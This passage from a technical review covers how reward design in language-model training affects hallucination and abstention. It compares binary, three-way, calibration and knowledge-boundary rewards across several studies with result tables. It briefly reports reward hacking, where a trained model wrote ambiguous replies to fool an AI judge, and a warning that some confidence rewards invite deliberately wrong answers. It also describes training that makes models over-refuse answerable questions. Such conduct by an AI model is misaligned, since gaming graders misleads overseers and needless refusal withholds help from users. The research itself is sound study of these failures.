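Benchmarks measure finished models rather than train them, so they don't directly cause hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They matter only if developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, or use the same kind of scoring as a reward. This is plausible, since companies compete on these scores, but the paper supports it with reasoning and a survey of benchmarks, not with training experiments. Shi and colleagues show that a binary reward can remove abstention, but not how much public benchmarks influence the rewards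 that companies use.

### Stating the penalty in the test

Some university entrance exams in India penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the confidence threshold t for answering and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

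Penalties for wrong answers were already common in research on hallucination, but most tests did not state the penalty in the question. Without that information, a higher penalty simply favours a more cautious model, so developers have no agreed target. If the question states the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers.

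They also want the penalty added to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. Another specialised hallucination test would leave the main incentive unchanged.

Changing the instructions without changing the reward would probably achieve little. Shi and colleagues told their models to reply "I don't know" when appropriate, but the models largely stopped doing so under ordinary RL, which gave no reward for it.

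Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The new title emphasises testing more than the original did. Pan and colleagues (2026) have applied the idea of a stated threshold to training. In their method, the user specifies a risk level t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above t.

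### When binary rewards reduce wrong answers

A binary reward also trains a model to be right more often, and this can outweigh the extra guessing. Every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, so

change in wrong answers = fall in abstentions − rise in correct answers.

If a model rarely abstains before RL, training can't remove many abstentions, so even a modest gain in accuracy will reduce errors. This happened when Gao and colleagues used a binary reward to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had rarely abstained on Natural Questions. Its correct answers rose to 56.3%, so its wrong answers were at most 43.7%, down from 55.3%.

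The PersonQA results went the other way. Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 percentage points more correct answers but apparently abstained 29 points less often. To answer 92% of the questions with no more errors than o1, o3 would have had to get 76% of all questions right instead of 59%.

Reasoning models sometimes abstain more than ordinary ones. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might use their reasoning to detect when they lack the knowledge to answer. The models date from 2024 and the comparison wasn't controlled, but the result is evidence against a simple rule that more RL means more guessing.

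Researchers also repeat the claim about binary rewards more often than they test it. Pan and colleagues, for example, say that such rewards encourage guessing, but they cite other work for this and don't include a binary reward in their own comparison.

How much accuracy can improve depends on the kind of question. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, answering 2 or 3. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably because it spells the word out first. On questions like this, a model can correct a wrong answer by working through the problem.

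A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. If it replaces 365 replies of "I don't know" with random dates, it can expect about one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and its total score under a binary reward will rise.

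## Rewards that rank a wrong answer below "I don't know"

Under the three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1, the same 365 random dates would score about −363 in total, and 365 abstentions would score 0. Most recent attempts to train on this reward use GRPO, and how well it works depends heavily on the other answers in each sampled group.

### From rewards to an update

GRPO turns each reward in a group into an advantage:

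advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To stop the model from changing too quickly, training limits the size of each update and usually adds a KL penalty.

Suppose the eight answers to the birthday question are two correct dates, five wrong dates and one "I don't know". The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25 with a binary reward and (2 − 5)/8 = −0.375 with the three-way reward. The table shows the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

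| Answer | Number in group | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.375 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.375 |

Only the three-way reward encourages the abstention. If the group had five correct dates and two wrong ones, the abstention's advantage would be −0.375, and training would discourage it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the three-way reward encourages abstaining when fewer than 50% of the attempted answers are correct.

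The model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong dates under either reward, however large the penalty. If one of the eight responses is an abstention instead, its advantage is +0.875 under the three-way reward, while all eight advantages are still zero under the binary reward.

### TruthRL

The best-known test of this idea is TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues first released in September 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with retrieved documents. They tested each method with and without retrieved documents on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two datasets whose questions require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

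The table shows results in percent, averaged over the four test sets. R-Tuning here means SFT with "I don't know" as the label for any question the model failed in all 256 attempts.

| Method | Llama, memory: correct | Wrong | Qwen, memory: correct | Wrong | Llama, documents: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
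| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| RL, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

Questions answered from memory are the better test of fabrication. On these, the Llama model trained on the three-way reward gave 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the prompted Llama model, and only 1 fewer correct answer. The same comparison for Qwen showed 49 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer correct ones.

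The last two rows are the most informative comparison because their rewards differ only in how they score "I don't know". The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, which gives the same advantages as 1 and 0 once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 cut Llama's wrong answers from memory from 63.3% to 20.5%, but it also reduced correct answers by 6 per 100 questions.

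The comparison with R-Tuning is less even because its lenient labels correspond to a penalty of about 0.004 for a wrong answer, whereas the RL models faced a penalty of 1. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from a stricter standard for answering. That can't be the full explanation, because Qwen abstained on 79% of questions when answering from memory after R-Tuning. Measured by correct minus incorrect answers, it even did slightly better than the three-way reward on Natural Questions (−0.9 against −1.6) and MuSiQue (−0.7 against −1.7), though a model that never answered would have beaten both with a score of 0. On MuSiQue, models trained with the three-way reward gave more wrong answers than correct ones in every setting.

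Wei and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO, using Llama given documents. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gave 41.0% correct and 51.1% wrong answers. When they repeated DPO with fresh pairs from the updated model, wrong answers fell to 31.7% by the third round, with 44.3% correct. The improvement suggests that fresh samples matter, although wrong answers rose to 42.8% in a fourth round. GRPO with the three-way reward matched the third round's rate of correct answers and gave only 18.8% wrong answers.

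On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the improvement came from the model getting better at answering from the documents. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained with ordinary SFT or the binary reward almost always gave wrong answers.

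The learned caution also carried over to grade-school mathematics, which the training data did not cover. Llama's correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. By contrast, the same model refused 91.3% of the problems after R-Tuning. Larger models gained less from the three-way reward, at least on CRAG. The percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones rose by 25.5 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and by 10.9 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

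### Changing the reward for abstaining

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for "I don't know". When Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 on CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and correct ones fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They concluded that zero was best, but their test score also gives zero for an abstention, so it favours a model trained with that reward. Going from 0 to +0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 6.1 correct ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

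Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested a wider range of outcomes on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions. The threshold in the table is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

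| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | none | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

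These results are close to what the thresholds predict. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 a model has nothing to gain by abstaining, and neither model abstained. Granite answers slightly under half the questions correctly, so if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should answer everything at a threshold of 37.5% and nothing at 50%. Its abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% between those thresholds, which is not far from that prediction.

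Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen's steadier behaviour to better internal calibration in the larger model. A simpler factor is that Qwen gets about two-thirds of the questions right, which puts its average accuracy above all four thresholds. It still seems to have some ability to choose when to answer, since its precision rose from 71% before RL to 82% with a reward of 0.3.

The researchers conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but the evidence is weak. With a reward of 0, Qwen gave as many wrong answers as before RL and about 10 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. With 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers and 17 fewer correct ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so chance could account for differences of several points.

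### Abstention that never appears, or takes over

The same study found the opposite problem on competition mathematics, where the answers are open-ended. Before RL, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 of GRPO's groups of eight responses would contain an abstention to reward. After RL with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because the model solved more problems.

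To make abstentions more common, Jha and colleagues added an SFT stage before RL. In one version, they labelled a random 30% of the training examples "I don't know". After this stage and RL with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model answered 35% of problems correctly and 26% wrongly. The researchers compare this with the original model and report that errors halved while accuracy fell by about 10 points. Compared with RL alone, however, the model gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems and 31 fewer correct ones.

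The other version used "I don't know" as the label for questions the original model had failed, as R-Tuning does. After this SFT, RL with an abstention reward of −0.25 produced a model that abstained on 81% of problems and solved 9%. RL with the same reward but no SFT produced a model that never abstained and solved 66%. The result of training therefore depends on how often the model abstains at the start, as well as on the reward.

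To find the cause of runaway abstention, Gao and colleagues examined the groups of answers that GRPO samples. They drew eight answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and excluded groups that couldn't affect abstention, such as those with no abstentions. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in every such group the three-way reward favours abstaining.

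A lower reward for abstaining does not weaken this push, because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is about +2.65 whether its reward is 0, +0.5 or −0.9. The gap between the two rewards appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The abstention reward's size matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

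Learning to abstain on hard questions can also make the model abstain more on easier ones, because it uses the same weights for both. Its samples then include fewer correct answers, which leaves fewer groups in which the reward favours answering. If the model abstains in all eight samples on every question, all the advantages are zero and the reward can no longer move it back towards answering.

When Gao and colleagues trained on 64 questions per update, the three-way reward quickly made the model abstain on every question. Batches of 128 and 256 avoided total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training. The TruthRL model abstained on only 24% of CRAG questions with documents, so collapse isn't inevitable. Documents make correct answers more common, which should help balance the groups.

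### Estimating the knowledge boundary during training

One way to limit needless abstention is to reward abstaining only on questions the model can't answer. Wei and colleagues tried this with labels made before training, giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed 256 times. The average score for correct minus incorrect answers fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated as what the model knew changed.

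Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, re-estimates the boundary each time it samples a group of eight answers. If at least one answer is correct, KARL treats the question as known and gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If none is correct, it gives +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

This rule also changes the threshold for answering. Suppose the other seven samples all attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. An eighth attempt has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven others are wrong, so its expected reward is 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. Answering is better when

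p > (1 − p)⁷,

which means above about 20%, compared with 50% for the ordinary three-way reward. The threshold rises as more samples abstain. With only three other attempts it is about 32%, and if all seven others abstain, abstaining is always the better choice. The new reward is therefore more lenient at first, but abstention can still feed on itself.

To avoid this, Gao and colleagues divided training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions used a binary reward, which gives no incentive to abstain, and the other half used the new reward. In the second, all questions used the new reward. They trained on Natural Questions alone, so the other rows of the table test how well the behaviour carries over to new subjects and formats. The results are for Llama.

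| Test questions | Prompt: correct | Wrong | Three-way: correct | Wrong | KARL: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7% | 55.3% | 34.9% | 11.5% | 42.7% | 16.7% |
| TriviaQA | 71.6% | 27.1% | 61.4% | 6.3% | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8% | 43.9% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.7% | 9.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 81.7% | 18.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
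| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 64.3% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 62.5% | 26.2% |

The model trained with the ordinary three-way reward lost only 4 correct answers per 100 on the kind of questions it was trained on, but 17 on biomedicine and 11 on general reasoning. KARL avoided most of this loss. On biomedicine it answered 24 more questions per 100 than the three-way model and got 77% of those right, so the three-way model had been refusing too often.

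With Qwen, the benefit on Natural Questions is less clear. KARL answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% for the three-way reward. Only 43% of KARL's additional answers were right, and the three-way reward scored higher on correct minus incorrect answers (6.8 against 2.1). One would expect a more lenient threshold for answering to add answers with an accuracy between 20% and 50%, so not all of KARL's extra correct answers are evidence of a better estimate of what the model knows.

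The results depended on how many questions used the binary reward and how difficult the training questions were. When the first stage used the binary reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behaviour because there were no abstentions to reward. Without any binary questions, the model abstained half the time and its correct answers fell to 36.0%. After training on questions that the original model already got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on just 0.5% of the Natural Questions test set and answered 51.0% wrongly.

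Pan and colleagues contrast their method, TIAR, with the reward described earlier that lets the user set a risk level (Wu and colleagues, 2026). TIAR keeps the ordinary rewards but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of abstaining, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are correct. It adds this term after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation.

In the group with two correct and five wrong dates, p̂ is 2/7, and the abstention's advantage rises from 0.44 to 0.87. The dates' advantages stay the same. If TIAR changed the reward for abstaining instead, the group's average would rise and the correct dates would lose some of their advantage. When Pan and colleagues tried that, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points, although this was a single run.

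The TIAR paper criticises the three-way reward for using a 50% threshold for every question. But TIAR's adjustment has the same sign as the advantage it modifies, positive when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and negative when the reverse is true. It strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold, so a large change in behaviour would be surprising.

The results fit this expectation. On AbstentionBench, TIAR balanced justified and missed abstentions better than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would do at least this well by chance more than a third of the time. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that TIAR scores best in five of six categories, but in their main results, which use one dataset per category, it leads or ties in two with Llama and three with Qwen. A weaker version of the adjustment did much worse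 than either the full version or no adjustment. They interpret this as instability at that setting, but with one run per setting it may equally be noise.

### What the grader can recognise

All of these methods need a reference answer for each training question and a grader to decide whether the model's answer matches it. The three-way reward is sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, but the grader recognises only half of its correct answers because the rest are worded differently from the reference. The model then appears to be right 40% of the time, and the reward trains it to abstain.

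This seems to have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check. The resulting model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions incorrectly, gave essentially no correct answers, and abstained on the rest. The model trained with the language-model judge and the same reward had answered 56.6% correctly.

Using a language model as the judge brings a different risk, reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that if the judge also decided what counted as an abstention, the trained model learned to avoid the penalty for errors by writing ambiguous replies. These could pass as correct if they happened to include the right answer and as uncertain if they did not. The researchers stopped this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining replies to the judge. Even then, the reward can't be calculated for a question with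 no recorded answer.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can always answer and state how confident it is. The user or developer can then decide which answers to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A wrong answer costs almost nothing if the model gives it a confidence near 0, and a full point if it claims to be certain.

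If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward works out at

E[R] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If the model has a 5% chance of getting a birthday right, its average reward is 0.0025 for stating 5% and −0.72 for stating 90%.

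Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that states 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.24 on average. It could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Adding the correctness term removes this incentive with the Brier score, but not with every measure of confidence. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score at the same weight, a deliberately wrong answer would receive a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

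Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues had earlier used RL for the same purpose in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025). Damani and colleagues describe that paper's reward as a logarithmic score with a limit on extreme values and no separate term for correctness. They warn that such a reward could lead larger models to give wrong answers on purpose. Their warning is based on the incentives the reward creates, and they do not report that this happened in the earlier study.

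For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including factual questions from SimpleQA and mathematics problems. The classifier in the table is a second 7B model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

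| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL, binary reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RL, correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the contrast with the binary reward is unsurprising, since the model trained on that reward was never trained to state its confidence. The classifier, a stronger baseline, came close on calibration but required a second large model.

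Training with the Brier term reduced calibration error more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the binary-reward model wrote such an analysis before giving a confidence score, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model would assign higher confidence to the right one only 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. A developer who turned low-confidence answers into "I don't know" would therefore let many errors through and lose many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues later combined the two approaches in CalibraRL, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward for answers and adjusts the reward for abstention to each group.

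Damani and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics, with and without a short SFT stage on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty. The SFT stage reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew during SFT.

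## Comparisons of imitation, reward and the two combined

In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, an SFT stage before RL improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Most studies make it hard to tell whether this result is typical, because they change the questions, the reward or the starting model along with the training method. A few recent studies keep more of these constant.

### The same questions and passages

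For CalibraRL, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with several methods on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They used the same five retrieved passages per question for every method and prompted the model to say "I don't know" unless it was confident.

The published results give truthfulness and the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the other shares can be calculated from these. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus truthfulness, and adding the published difference to it gives the share of correct answers. For example, R-Tuning with Llama has a truthfulness of 83.95%, so the share of wrong answers is 16.05%. Adding the difference of 14.46 points gives 30.51% correct answers. The table shows Llama's averages over the three datasets.

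| Method | Truthfulness | Correct minus incorrect | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 69.3% | 2.2% | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| SFT on reference answers | 47.4% | −5.4% | 47.2% | 52.6% | 0.2% |
| R-Tuning | 84.0% | 14.5% | 30.5% | 16.1% | 53.4% |
| DPO (a method called DTA) | 68.5% | 6.5% | 38.0% | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| RL, binary reward | 53.9% | 7.7% | 53.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
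| RL, three-way reward (TruthRL) | 79.7% | 21.9% | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| CalibraRL | 85.8% | 21.8% | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

Plain SFT and binary RL both trained the model to answer almost everything, and about half of its answers were wrong. R-Tuning, which uses "I don't know" as the label for questions beyond the model's knowledge, led to fewer wrong answers than TruthRL. But TruthRL answered 16 more questions per 100 and got about 12 of those right, so if a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, R-Tuning made it abstain too often.

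Most of that advantage came from TriviaQA, the easiest of the three datasets, where TruthRL gave 18 more correct answers per 100 than R-Tuning and only 3 more wrong ones. On HotpotQA it gave about 5 more of each. With Qwen, the two methods hardly differed on average. R-Tuning gave 36.1% correct and 22.7% wrong answers, and TruthRL gave 38.3% and 22.9%. A fixed three-way reward therefore clearly beat abstention SFT with only one of the two models.

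CalibraRL beat R-Tuning on both counts with both models. It scores an attempted answer with

R = 2y − 1 − ½(c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. A wrong date scores −1.41 if c is 0.9, but only −1.02 if c is 0.2. For abstaining, the reward is

R = q − ½,

where q is the estimated probability that the model would get the question right less than half the time. The estimate starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and updates it with the other answers in the group. With two correct dates and five wrong ones, q is 0.86 and "I don't know" earns +0.36. With five correct and two wrong, it earns −0.36.

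Much of the effect on Llama seems to come from abstaining more often. Compared with TruthRL, CalibraRL gave about 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 6 fewer correct ones. This may be because the squared term lowers the reward for nearly every answer. If c is 0.8 and the reward for abstaining is zero, the term raises the threshold for answering from 50% to about 57%. Qwen improved more, with about 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 than TruthRL and 2 more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so small differences may be due to chance.

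All of these models could read passages, so abstaining well also depended on noticing when the passages lacked the answer. The results might differ for questions answered from memory.

### The same number of examples

RL and SFT can train on the same questions but different amounts of data. CalibraRL sampled 32 answers to each of about 9,000 questions, nearly 300,000 in all, whereas SFT usually has one demonstration per question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined how much this difference matters for reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

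SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL on the general tasks. SFT with about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had sampled, came close. Adding 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match RL's total number of samples, brought SFT level with RL. When 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, SFT did better than RL. This still required RL to train the model that supplied most of the solutions.

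Hou and colleagues didn't measure hallucination, and their training on incorrect solutions would be poorly suited to reducing it. They suggest that these solutions helped because some of the steps were right. A wrong birthday contains no correct steps, so imitating it would teach a model to fabricate. The nearest equivalent for factual questions is Yang and colleagues' version with one demonstration per attempt. Comparing that method with RL, using equal numbers of samples, would be fairer to SFT than the usual comparisons of R-Tuning with RL.

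### Customer-support agents

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison that ended in a working product. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer customers' questions about a company's referral programme. The agent could search a knowledge base and look up customer records. Instead of answering, it could ask a question, transfer the customer to a human operator or leave the referral service.

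Old replies by human operators were the obvious demonstrations to train on, but the researchers could fully support only about 75% of the factual claims in them from sources the agent could access. This was often because the operators had seen customer records that the agent couldn't. Ortega and colleagues described this problem of a demonstrator who knows more than the imitator. The researchers rewrote the replies to remove unsupported claims, but an agent trained on the rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in only 55% of cases.

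They therefore trained their main SFT agent on conversations conducted by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, after discarding those in which a judge model found a hallucination. They trained another agent with GRPO. The reward measured how many of the agent's claims the retrieved evidence supported and how many of the operators' verifiable claims the agent covered, with penalties for breaking service rules. The table shows results on 500 past conversations. The judge flagged answers that made an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule.

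| Training | Answered | Answers flagged | Flagged answers per 100 conversations | Unflagged answers per 100 conversations | Customer's need addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 68.6% | 50 | 23 | 89.0% |
| SFT | 60.2% | 13.6% | 8 | 52 | 80.4% |
| GRPO | 88.9% | 8.6% | 8 | 81 | 71.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 77.0% | 9.4% | 7 | 70 | 74.2% |

All three trained agents gave seven or eight flagged answers per 100 conversations. The GRPO agent gave many more answers without increasing that number, but more of its replies failed to address what the customer wanted.

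Human reviewers later assessed 800 live conversations for each agent, without knowing which agent had written the answers. They found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the SFT agent's answers and 0.6% of the GRPO agent's. The offline judge found a similar difference for facts drawn from outside the evidence, the errors closest to fabrication (6.0% against 0.8%), but a much smaller one for distortions of the evidence (10.2% against 8.0%).

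The two agents differed in much more than the choice between imitation and reward:

- The GRPO agent started from the original model, not from the SFT agent, so the fall from 5.0% to 0.6% is not evidence for running SFT first.
- SFT updated all the model's weights, while GRPO trained a small set of added ones.
- The SFT data came from 8,178 filtered conversations by GPT-5.5, and the GRPO agent practised on 4,270 historical ones.
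- The final GRPO reward included ten checks based on experts' reviews of earlier answers, and the researchers had chosen it after testing several other rewards on the same 500 conversations.

On a fresh sample of 500 conversations, the judge still flagged fewer of the GRPO agent's answers (7.1% against 11.2%), so repeated use of the first set can't explain the whole difference. The choice of reward mattered too, since GRPO did worse than SFT under two narrower rewards. The judge flagged 24.8% of answers when Stoianov and colleagues rewarded only the share of supported claims, and 76.7% when they rewarded only coverage of the operators' verified claims.

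### Reasoning models trained with SFT, RL or both

Wider comparisons of finished models seem to favour combining SFT and RL. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models trained with SFT followed by RL tended to hallucinate less than their counterparts. Models trained with RL alone, or with SFT alone on a stronger model's reasoning, tended to hallucinate more. Yao and colleagues suggest that RL without SFT is unstable.

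*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, covers a small sample of twelve pairs of models. All four that combined SFT and RL improved on both datasets, while the three trained only with RL got worse on TriviaQA. The review warns that the data, rewards and optimisation changed along with the order of training. A developer who invests in both stages may also have better data, which could produce the same pattern.

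Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, had less favourable results. On three other benchmarks, they found many more hallucinations after large-scale RL and after SFT on long chains of reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that contrasts the two studies, reports that Li and Ng found RL often increased hallucination even after SFT. The benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions, and one of their measures counts false judgements rather than invented answers. Neither study shows whether SFT should come first, because neither varied only that choice.

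### Pipelines with a cold start

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to reduce fabrication in reasoning models by checking their chains of thought as well as their answers. The method uses a cold start followed by GRPO with the reward

R = format + correctness + facts.

The format term is +1 if the output has the required layout and −1 if not. The correctness term is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The facts term is the share of claims in the chain of thought that a knowledge base supports. Leaving the format and facts terms aside, an answer with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so answering is better than refusing only when p is above two-thirds.

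The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 300 SimpleQA questions. The shares of correct answers are calculated from the published shares of wrong answers and refusals.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| DPO | 4.0% | 88.0% | 8.0% |
| RL, TruthRL's reward | 1.3% | 61.0% | 37.7% |
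| KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

KnowRL gave 61 fewer wrong answers than the original model and the same number of correct ones, 5 out of 300. This is weak evidence that it learned which questions to refuse, because the original model was right so rarely that refusing 61 more questions at random would have removed only one or two correct answers. SFT and DPO made the model answer more often, which added both correct and wrong answers.

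TruthRL's simpler reward did nearly as well as KnowRL's. On the other model in the study, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, it led to fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA (56.0% against 60.3%), so the fact-checking may have contributed little to the fall in wrong answers. The effect of the cold start is also unclear, because the comparison doesn't include KnowRL without it. A later reproduction, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), found that models trained without the original cold start collapsed into refusing to answer, though the learning rate also mattered.

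In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) removed each training stage in turn. They wanted a model to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. One example asks for x² + y but never defines y. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then ran GRPO on the mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

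On unanswerable problems, the reward was 0.3 for "I don't know", plus 0.7 if a verifier accepted the explanation, and 0 for anything else. On answerable problems, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know". The table shows results on a test set of about 2,900 questions. The last column gives the share of all unanswerable questions that the model both refused to answer and explained correctly.

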